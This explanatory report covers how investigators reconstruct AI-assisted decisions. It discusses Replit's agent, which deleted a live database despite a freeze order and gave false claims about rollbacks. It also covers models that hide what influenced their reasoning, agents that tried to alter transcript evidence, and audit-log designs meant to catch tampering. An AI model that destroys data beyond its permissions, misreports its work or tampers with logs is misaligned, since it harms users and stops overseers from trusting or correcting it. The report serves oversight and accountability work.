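None of this proves that the agent intended to deceive, and Lemkin needed to check the claim either way. Replit needs to know whether the agent was guessing or misreporting, because access to the documentation may stop it from guessing about rollbacks but will not help if it misreports results it has already received.

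Even a complete chat may differ from what the model received. In a February changelog, Replit (2026) describes how the agent compresses its memory while the user keeps working. If the agent already did something similar in July 2025, the compression could have dropped or weakened Lemkin's order to freeze, even though he could still see it on his screen. A log for investigators should therefore store the model's input at each step.

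### Why the apology is weak evidence

When Lemkin found the database gone, he asked the agent whether it had deleted everything "without permission during a code and action freeze". It agreed, and in later answers it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. Headline writers treated these answers as a confession.

Lemkin's question already contained the accusation, and a language model can produce a fluent admission by elaborating on it. The model has the text of the session but no record of the computation that led it to issue the command, so its later explanation is roughly what a stranger might write after reading the same chat. The explanation may still be right, so investigators should use it as a lead. They can check the query log to see whether the database had returned empty results shortly before the deletion,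 but they have no way to check whether the agent panicked, and the word probably means nothing here.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested such explanations by inserting sentences into the reasoning that models write before they answer. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely acknowledged the influence when asked. When the inserted reasoning was plausible, Qwen3-235B had the highest disclosure rate, at 70.9 per cent. When it was extreme, and obviously responsible for the changed answer, the same model's rate fell to 17.9 per cent and most others' came close to zero. This is discouraging for incident investigations, which mostly concern behaviour that looks extreme.

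### Experiments with planted hints

The reasoning a model writes before it acts, often called its *chain of thought*, might be better evidence than an explanation it gives later. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test with 12 models whose parameters anyone can download.

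Young first gave each model 498 questions without hints. He then added six kinds of hint, one at a time, always pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer; another referred to an answer the model had supposedly given in an earlier conversation. This produced 41,832 runs, including 10,276 in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the hint about a supposed earlier answer least often, at 35.5 per cent.

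DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test, almost twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain much of the gap. Because the scores differ so much, a single figure is not a reliable measure of how honestly a model reports its reasoning.

In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

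| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

An organisation that stores only the visible answers would miss the hint in about two thirds of these cases. Storing the thinking text as well would reduce that to about one in eight. But some providers do not release the thinking text, which is why *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* left out closed models.

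*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives a good reason not to read these figures as rates of dishonesty. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion may nudge a model towards an answer, and the model may then write down steps that really do lead it there. Its account would be incomplete but not false. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

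A mention of the relevant influence in the thinking text gives an investigator a useful lead, but its absence proves little. The experiments also used short exam questions with one planted influence, whereas Lemkin's agent had worked for days on a large project, with many instructions and results that could have affected what it did. The error rates from the experiments therefore do not apply to such a session.

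### Searching large sets of transcripts

Replit would also want to know whether its agent had given users other than Lemkin the same false information about rollbacks. A popular product has too many sessions for people to read them all, but investigators can search them with tools such as Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute. Investigators describe the behaviour they are looking for, and a language model searches the transcripts and classifies what it finds.

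Such classifications can depend heavily on the method. Young did not test either tool, but he classified the same 10,276 cases in two ways. The first method searched for telltale phrases, had three language models vote on unclear cases, and found an acknowledgement in 82.6 per cent of cases. The second used Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge and found one in 69.7 per cent. For Qwen3.5-27B the results were 98.9 and 68.3 per cent, so it ranked first by one method and seventh by the other.

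The methods partly measured different things. The first needed only a matching phrase, while Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The three voting models were also given only 4,000 characters of the thinking text, so they could miss anything outside that passage. Young did not have people label a sample by hand, so the gap shows that at least one method was often wrong about dependence, but not how often either was right.

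Human checks matter even more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 sessions contain a false claim about rollbacks, and a tool finds 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It will flag 45 sessions that contain a false claim and 199 that don't. Checking those 244 takes far less reading than checking all 10,000, but counting them all as real cases would overstate the problem nearly fivefold.

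Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged sessions. If they read 300 and find no missed cases, the rate of missed cases among all unflagged sessions could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, or almost 100 sessions. When the tool flags a claim as false, somebody still has to check it against the records, because the transcript alone often does not show whether the claim is true.

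### Replaying a session

A replay runs the session again from a saved point, sometimes with one thing changed. The planted-hint experiments similarly compare a model's answers to the same question with and without the hint.

Engineers could copy the Replit project from just before the deletion, disconnect the copy from all live systems and let the agent continue. They could test the agent's own explanation by running some sessions in which the queries return nothing and others in which they return normal records. If the agent deletes the database in 12 of 50 runs with empty results and 2 of 50 with normal ones, the empty results probably raise the risk. If the numbers are similar, the explanation was probably wrong. Engineers could also vary the freeze order, for example by repeating it immediately before the agent's next step.

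Investigators can learn very little from a single replay because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an agent deletes the database in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 replays will include no deletion. Investigators would need 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Young set his models to the least random setting and fixed the seed, a number that controls random choices, but not every provider supports this.

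The replay also needs the original model, which the provider may since have changed or retired. Replit's checkpoints preserve the files, the conversation, the agent's memory and the database, but Replit does not list the model version among their contents, so engineers would have to find it elsewhere.

As with reliance drills, the results describe a tendency, and only the original records can establish what the agent did on 18 July.

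### What Replit changed

Two days after the deletion, Masad announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as a beta version that gave developers their own database for testing changes. Under Replit's current rules, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads its data through a read-only copy. This is a far better safeguard than a freeze declared in a chat because it protects the data even if the agent ignores every instruction.

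If a user had copied an older app, the original, the copy and their published versions could still share one database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

Replit also improved the agent's use of documentation, according to a summary of its post *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. That documentation has to be current, because rollbacks have changed. A rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and restoring a live database requires a separate procedure. The agent's statement that a rollback would not bring back live data was false in July 2025, but it would be true of an ordinary rollback today.

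The changes to planning are less convincing. In September 2025, Replit introduced a Plan mode, in which users could discuss a project with the agent without letting it change code or data (Replit, 2025). SaaStr had already objected that such a mode would not enforce a freeze. Replit's later documentation describes no separate mode, so users ask for a plan in ordinary language and must say explicitly if they do not want the agent to carry it out. This again relies on the agent to follow an instruction, although the restrictions on the live database now limit the damage if it does not.

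The user's role is now clearer. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for instance by removing a column, and Replit applies those changes to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could delete data, offers a test on a temporary copy and waits for the user's approval. A user who approves without reading the warning can still lose live data. To tell that user from one who got no warning, investigators would need a record of what the approval screen displayed and whether the user ran the test.

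## Audit trails for language-model systems

Replit's approval screen is only one step in the history an investigator needs. To find out why a customer lost data, she also has to know which version of the agent was running, who released it and whether anybody agreed to skip a test beforehand. She also needs some assurance that nobody has changed these records since. In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed that organisations keep all of this in one audit trail for each system built on a language model. The trail should be tamper-evident, meaning an auditor can detect a later change even if nothing prevented it.

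### Capture, storage and use

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing software report each event as it happens. The storage layer keeps the events in a single append-only sequence, so programs can add entries but are not supposed to change or remove old ones. The top layer gives auditors tools for filtering entries, comparing two versions of a system, checking for tampering and exporting evidence.

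Every entry in the audit trail has a time, an author, an event type and identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment. An auditor can therefore assemble the history of one system even if its entries come from several departments.

| Stage | What the trail records |
|---|---|
| Model selection | The model's version and source, licence restrictions, intended and excluded uses, the responsible owner |
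| Adaptation and testing | Versions of the training data, code and prompts; test results and what the tests covered |
| Deployment | When a version went live, for which users, and with which prompts, settings and safety filters |
| Monitoring | Use of the system, triggered filters, changes in performance, incidents and what staff did about them |

Many development tools already log the technical events. The proposal is more original in also recording human decisions as separate entries. An *approval* authorises a step such as a release. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a statement that someone vouches for, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each entry records who made the decision, their reasons, the scope and any conditions, and points to supporting documents.

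If a hospital releases a new version of its software before the planned safety test, the software's history would show only the release. A recorded waiver would also show who accepted the risk and until when. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that an organisation's rules for a high-risk system could require an approval entry before every deployment. But a manager could satisfy that rule by typing "approved as discussed", which would give investigators very little information.

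Often a vendor holds part of the history and does not want to share it. The vendor can instead publish a signed reference to an entry, with the model's version and a few general statements. An auditor can later check that the vendor has not replaced the entry, but still needs the vendor's cooperation to read it.

Ojewale and colleagues have written a small open-source library that implements part of the design. Developers attach it to their training and server software with a few lines of code, and managers enter the details of an approval or waiver through a command-line tool. Ojewale and colleagues claim "modest overhead" but report neither measurements nor a trial in a working organisation.

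### The clinical-notes investigation

Ojewale and colleagues use the audit trail to examine the late follow-ups in their hypothetical health system, where doctors draft visit notes with an assistant called NoteAssist. A committee had approved NoteAssist for a limited rollout in adult primary care, on the understanding that doctors would review and edit every suggestion.

| Investigators' question | Does the trail answer it? |
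|---|---|
| Which version of NoteAssist was in use at each visit? | Yes |
| Which templates and settings shaped the follow-up plans, and when did they change? | Yes |
| Who approved the wider rollout, and on what evidence? | Yes, as far as people wrote down their reasons |
| Did the training and test data cover the relevant fields of medicine? | Only if the vendor shares its entries |
| Did NoteAssist omit a recommendation from this patient's plan? | Only if the hospital also kept the text of the draft |
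| How often did doctors accept drafts with few edits? | Not from the event types in the proposal |
| Did this doctor check the draft? | No |

The questions about versions and templates can narrow the search a great deal. Suppose a hospital changed a template on 3 March, and late follow-ups rose from 4 to 12 per 1,000 patients with abnormal results, with the same doctors and the same workload. The most likely explanation is the template, since the doctors are unlikely to have all become careless on the same day. The doctors may still be partly at fault, because a careful reader might have noticed what the new template left out. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events and not their causes.

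The missing record of doctors' edits is a more serious gap, because the safety office wanted to know whether doctors relied too much on the drafts. The proposal says a trail should link outputs to the decisions they influence, but none of its named event types records what a doctor did with a draft. By default, the library stores little more about each response than a hash, a kind of fingerprint. The hospital could use the hash to find drafts that doctors signed unchanged, but not to tell a corrected comma from a rewritten plan, because either change produces a different fingerprint. To tell those apart, it must keep both the draft and the signed note. Even then, an unchanged draft may simply have been a good one, so the trail needs a decision log to support it.

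### Three records in a chain

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which the library uses, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Even an extra space changes the hash, so an organisation has to write its records in one fixed format.

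In a hash chain, each record's hash covers the record's content and the hash of the record before it:

*hash of record n* = *H*(content of record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

In version B of the invented insurance case, the summary omitted the patient's muscle weakness and the reviewer could not open the neurologist's letter. A chain for that version might look like this, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

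| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI recommendation | Deny the claim; the summary lists pain, medication and scan results | none | 7c1e |
| 2. Human approval | The reviewer approves the denial | 7c1e | 90ab |
| 3. Execution | The software sends the refusal | 90ab | e95a |

After the patient complains, somebody at the insurer adds a false line to record 1 saying that the system had not processed an attached letter. The line makes the summary look less misleading and shifts suspicion to the reviewer, who seems to have ignored a warning. But the edit changes record 1's hash to b40d, while record 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

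An operator who controls the whole log can repair it:

1. It writes b40d into record 2 and recalculates that record's hash, which becomes 33f0.
2. It writes 33f0 into record 3 and recalculates again, which gives 21f7.

The chain now passes every check, and the only sign of the forgery is that the last hash used to be e95a. If the hospital or a regulator received e95a on the day of the refusal, it can prove that the insurer rewrote the log, but nobody can prove this if the insurer held the only copy of that hash.

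*BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. It also notes that someone can remove records from the end, because records 1 and 2 form a valid chain without record 3. Its verification software therefore accepts an entry count and the latest hash, both stored outside the log.

Recalculating the chain can expose an employee who edits one entry, but not tampering by the organisation itself. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate the check when they write that auditors can use it to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the trail. Their library keeps the chain in an ordinary file, which the organisation could rewrite, and they mention outside timestamping only as an option for stronger versions.

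Digital signatures help if the operator does not control all the keys. If the reviewer signs record 2, which includes the hash of record 1, the insurer cannot change the recommendation without a new signature from her. But the employer often issues and administers those keys.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

An insurer can't send its regulator a message after every record, and it should not have to reveal thousands of other patients' claims to prove that one record is genuine. A Merkle tree solves both problems. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For four records with the hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄:

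*root* = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

The insurer gives only the root to the regulator. To prove later that record 2 was in the tree, the insurer discloses record 2, *h*₁ and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The patient's lawyer hashes record 2 and combines the result with *h*₁. The lawyer then combines that with the hash of records 3 and 4 and compares the outcome with the regulator's root.

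Each doubling of the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among 1,048,576 (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. At 512 bytes per record, checking the whole chain would mean reading about 537 megabytes. The proof shows that a record was in the tree when the insurer calculated the root, but not that the tree contained every record it should have.

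Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and roots published outside the organisation. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last event because no later record contained that event's hash. Adding Merkle trees exposed these changes too. Neither the chain nor the trees exposed a complete alternative history, which an operator can create by recalculating every hash. Comparison with the published roots exposed all ten such histories.

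Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. Publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing effort on a test network and assumed the prices. At one event per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of events that no root yet covers.

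Most organisations could use something simpler than a blockchain. As Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper if both sides agree on it in advance, and storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. An insurer could email its root to the regulator every evening, though this would leave one day's records unprotected. A blockchain makes most sense when two companies end up in a dispute without having chosen a witness beforehand.

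*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains that a published root proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not when the recorded event took place. The screenshots in *Mata v. Avianca* were undated. A root published before the first filing would have proved that Schwartz had already asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, while one published in June would have left the date open. A lost record cannot be restored from its root, which, like the upload confirmation in McGee's Tesla, proves only that somebody once had the data.

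Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary of the inquiry into the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, reports that agents tried to alter transcript evidence. This is a good reason to keep logs where an agent cannot reach them.

### Matching the approval to the action

Even a perfectly preserved chain may not show whether the software did what the person approved. If a reviewer approves a payment of $1,800 and the software pays $18,000, a record that contains only "approved" fits both amounts. Zhao and colleagues therefore want every approval to include the exact values that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient, the amount or the file.

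In a hypothetical case, policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment before an AI agent sends an email. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing message passes through keep separate logs. For one email, the server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved the recipient and a file, which it identified by its hash. Four seconds later, the gateway recorded the delivery of a file with the same hash to the same recipient, so the email complied with the policy.

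For another email, the agent's log contained a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server had issued no permission. Zhao and colleagues count this as a violation, provided the server's log is complete, although the user may well have clicked "yes". That email is enough to disprove the company's claim that a person approves every external email, whereas an auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log with a permission to prove it.

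An auditor at the insurer could proceed in the same way:

1. She compares the claim number, decision, amount and recipient in the approval with those in the payment system.
2. She checks that the approval came before the action, from somebody with the authority to give it.
3. She counts how often the software used the approval.
4. She searches for actions that nobody approved.

An agent that repeats a failed step or restarts after a crash may carry out one approved action several times, so Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, store an execution count with each approval. The software can also run most of these checks before it acts and block a mismatch such as an $18,000 payment, which is much better than discovering it at the next audit.

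Bindschaedler and colleagues also record the approval prompt that the person saw. If the insurer stored the displayed summary as well, investigators could compare it with the AI system's original.

A match does not mean the decision was right. In both versions of the insurance case, the reviewer approved a denial and the insurer sent exactly that denial.

Zhao and colleagues also accept one approval for a batch if it lists every item, because they think asking a person to confirm each action separately may encourage automation bias. That is sensible for a few routine documents going to the same lawyer. But Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches of 50, and listing every claim would not have made their review more thorough.

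### Overhead and testing

Some of the designs published since January have much more evidence behind them than others. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these designs, an outside ledger that keeps a separate record of what an agent sends and does.

| Design | Published in 2026 | Measured overhead | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | January | None | Demonstration library |
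| Brömme | September | None | None; describes an architecture |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | September | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Simulated agent runs and 38 events from real coding tasks |
| Dai and colleagues | September | A ledger 2.78 times the size of the records it checks | 364 runs of coding agents, plus deliberately falsified records |
| Shah and Kathrotia | November | 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven types of record, 81.6 for the eighth; 524 bytes on average | 240 constructed agent runs |

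Logging takes negligible time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, it took 48 microseconds per record, including 20 for plain logging, while a language model usually needs seconds to answer. A claims reviewer who handles 60 claims a day for 210 days a year would generate 37,800 records at three per claim. By these figures, a year's records would require less than two seconds of computing time and about 19 megabytes of storage.

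The records are so small partly because much of the content, such as the letters and prompts, is stored separately, with only its hash in the chain. That content takes up far more space, especially for agents that work from screenshots, where Shah and Kathrotia expect hundreds of megabytes or more per thousand records. Storing it separately also helps protect privacy. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an organisation can open three events for an auditor and keep the rest closed.

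The two designs with detailed measurements protect against different things. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume the operator may rewrite its log, so they publish the roots. Shah and Kathrotia exclude that possibility, but they record more of what happens inside an agent, including what it loses when it compresses its memory. In a benchmark they cite, compression preserved only 17 per cent of users' restrictions on average. If Replit's agent had kept such records, investigators could have seen whether Lemkin's order to freeze the code was still in the model's input when the agent deleted his database.

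Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 of their 240 runs. A log of only the agent's tool calls (its commands to other software) exposed 16.7 per cent of the faults, while their full records exposed 98.3 per cent, with no false alarms in the other runs. But Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their records were meant to reveal, so the detection rate for unexpected failures in a real company could be much lower.

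Bindschaedler and colleagues omit the model's written reasoning because it may contain private information and some providers forbid customers to log it. These concerns are reasonable, but the omission can remove useful evidence. In more than half of the cases in Young's experiments with planted hints, the hint was mentioned only in the thinking text.

### Records that are false or missing from the start

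A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it is false. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a coding agent's *harness*, the program that runs the agent's commands and writes its log. They made the harness falsify 28 logs as it wrote them, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and adding a sentence the model never produced in the other 14. All 28 logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

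Such gaps also arise without manipulation. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model made several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither it nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in those logs showed that calls were missing.

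The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second record that the harness cannot write to. A separate program logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, the processes the harness starts, and the files it changes. Software then compares the two records to find events missing from the harness's log and entries that appear only there, which may be invented.

The ledger exposed all 28 falsified logs. In a stricter test, with the rules fixed beforehand, it exposed 64 of 66 altered logs and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. Reading the logs without the ledger worked much less well. The three language models that Dai and colleagues tried identified between 49 and 85 per cent of the altered logs in an earlier set, and the model that identified the most also wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the genuine logs. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, identified 37 per cent.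 Tools that search transcripts with a language model therefore can't replace an independent record.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model made these assessments from the source code, and a second model from another company also found no such record. Standards bodies are still drafting guidance on logging, so record-keeping may improve.

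The outside ledger also needs a trustworthy keeper, because the operator could rewrite it. The model's provider may have its own copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their ledger exactly. An organisation that signs a zero data retention agreement loses this second copy.

A second record exposes an event missing from the first only if it captured that event. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The auditor can tell that an email is missing from the log, but not whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it. If the email had also bypassed the gateway, nobody would have looked for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. A hash chain over Uber's spot-check records would likewise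 have preserved every recorded violation without showing how many checks had taken place.

Approval records are also limited because they show that somebody used the reviewer's account to approve a particular action, but not that she read or understood the request. A second log cannot show this either. The approval records in versions A and B of the insurance case could be identical except for the time.

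*Mandato* (2026) proposes digitally signed permissions for AI agents. It describes plans to measure how long people take to confirm a request and how often they abandon one, but reports no results yet. A typical confirmation time of a second or two would be a clear warning, as it was at Cigna. Longer times are harder to interpret, because reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a request open while they do something else.

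## The EU AI Act's rules on logs and oversight roles

All of these designs for audit trails are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for *high-risk* AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants and cameras that identify people by their faces. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign suitable people to oversee them.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (Annex I). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal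 of the European Union, cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. The duties could therefore begin before the standards are ready.

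### How the Act divides the duties

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the duties in their current form.

| Article | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs |
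| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign suitable overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 requires logs that can be used to trace how the system functioned, so that people can identify risks or substantial changes, follow the system's performance after release and monitor its operation. It does not list the events that a log must contain. It also contains nothing about the person who used the output, except for one kind of system.

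Under Article 14, the provider must enable that person to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and the planted errors still made their reasoning worse.

Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A recruiter who needs her manager's permission to overrule the software arguably lacks that authority, even if her job description grants it. The Omnibus did not change this duty, but it weakened a more general one. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

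Six months is a short minimum for keeping logs. The Cigna patient with the vitamin D test waited seven months for an independent reviewer to find in his favour, and the lawyers in the Tesla case began asking for crash data four years after the crash. The Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, although data protection law may shorten it. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might still find out how a system was supposed to work long after the logs of how it handled a particular application are gone.

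### A rejected job application

Recruitment is a better test of these rules than the invented insurance case, because the rules might not cover the insurer's system. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not claims handling.

In another invented case, a catering company uses an outside provider's software to screen 900 applications for a job as kitchen manager. The software summarises each CV and gives it a score from 0 to 100. In its instructions, the provider warns that the software sometimes misreads two-column CVs and tells recruiters to open each CV before rejecting the applicant. To save time, the company tells its recruiters to open only CVs that score at least 40.

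One applicant's two-column CV lists the food-safety certificate the job requires. The summary states that she lacks the certificate, and the software gives her 31 points. A recruiter rejects her after eight seconds without opening the CV.

The output was misleading because it contained a false statement. But the recruiter did not follow it blindly, because the company had not made opening this CV part of her role. The company was at fault for the missing check because it ignored the provider's instructions, which broke Article 26.

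An investigator could establish this without a log by comparing the provider's instructions with the company's rules for its recruiters. The Act requires the provider to write the instructions, but it does not expressly require the company to keep old versions of its own rules. If the company has since quietly changed the threshold, the recruiter may look careless.

The five questions from the insurance case show what else the Act leaves open.

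| Question | What the Act requires | What it does not expressly require |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system produce, from which input and in which version? | Logs that make its functioning traceable | The CV, summary, score and version for each applicant |
| What did the software show the recruiter? | A design that lets her interpret the output | A copy of what she saw |
| What could she check, and what did she check? | Instructions, and the ability to disregard the output | A record of whether she opened the CV |
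| What did she think before the advice, and what after it? | A design that lets her remain aware of automation bias | Her initial judgement or her reasons |
| Who had the duty and the power to stop the decision? | An overseer with competence, training, authority and support | Her name in the record of each decision |

Many providers will log some of the items in the last column anyway, because it is hard to trace how a system functioned without its inputs and outputs. They have much less reason to record what a recruiter opened or thought. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission-hosted forum Futurium, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing what it looked like at a specific decision. The catering company could easily document that oversight occurred by storing 900 approvals.

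The company must tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about her. Under Article 86, she can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if she considers the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This gives the company a good reason to have its recruiters write down why they reject people. But the company could also write the explanation after she complains, which would make it weaker evidence.

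A pattern of such errors triggers further duties. If two-column CVs are common in one country, the software may put applicants from that country at a disadvantage. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and a deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. But to identify one, the company would have to compare the summaries with the CVs, which its own rules discourage.

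### Stricter rules for remote biometric identification

The exception in Article 12 concerns remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people without their active involvement, for instance by comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists the minimum that these systems must be able to record:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
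- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 14 adds that a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This exception is large because the police and border authorities are the most obvious users of such systems. The minimum logging requirements have no such exception, so the system must still be able to record who verified a match.

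These are the only systems for which the Act expressly requires the log to identify the people who checked the result. An investigator could learn from the entry whom to question, but not whether the two officers compared the faces carefully. If the second officer already knew the first one's answer, the verification was hardly separate, but the Act does not expressly require a record of this. Uber also required two employees to agree before it dismissed a driver, and it lost in court because it could not show what they had contributed.

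The minimum also leaves out the input data for searches that led to no match, so it gives investigators little help in finding people the system should have recognised but missed.

### What the draft standards add

Providers can turn to technical standards for the details that Article 12 omits. These standards are voluntary, but once the EU has listed one in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. As the European Commission explains, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. A regulator who thinks that such a system logs too little would have to prove it.

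The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a logging standard, prEN 18229-1. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it, on 28 May 2026. It is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice, according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, which would leave about six months before the first duties begin. The Commission still has to review the standard before the EU can list it.

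The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The catering company's software would pass that test even though it misread the CV, because it was the right version and was doing what it was intended to do.

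Two other passages in the draft are more useful for investigating a joint decision. The definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a provider could treat it as an event when a recruiter rejects someone without opening the CV, though the definition does not require this. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires logs to be kept until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months. A clause on the people involved in a review appears only in the part on remote biometric identification.

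The draft European standard refers to an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the Act. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026. An undated ISO/IEC listing, *Artificial intelligence*, also shows it as a final draft and describes it as setting out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events.

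VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German technology association, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. In that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators all trigger logging. An entry could include error messages, the time and, where privacy permits, the user's identity. If "intervention" covers only steps that change what the system does, the log will show when a recruiter overrules the software but may not show when one accepts its recommendation. It would then contain the least information about the decisions in which a recruiter could have followed the software blindly. A provider can avoid this by logging every decision a recruiter makes, including those that agree with the software.

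A companion draft, prEN 18229-3, covers transparency and human oversight. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, plans to adopt it unchanged. The institute's notice, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The logging draft has the same main audience. Neither is aimed mainly at deployers such as the catering company, whose own rule caused half of the problem.

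### Green's objection

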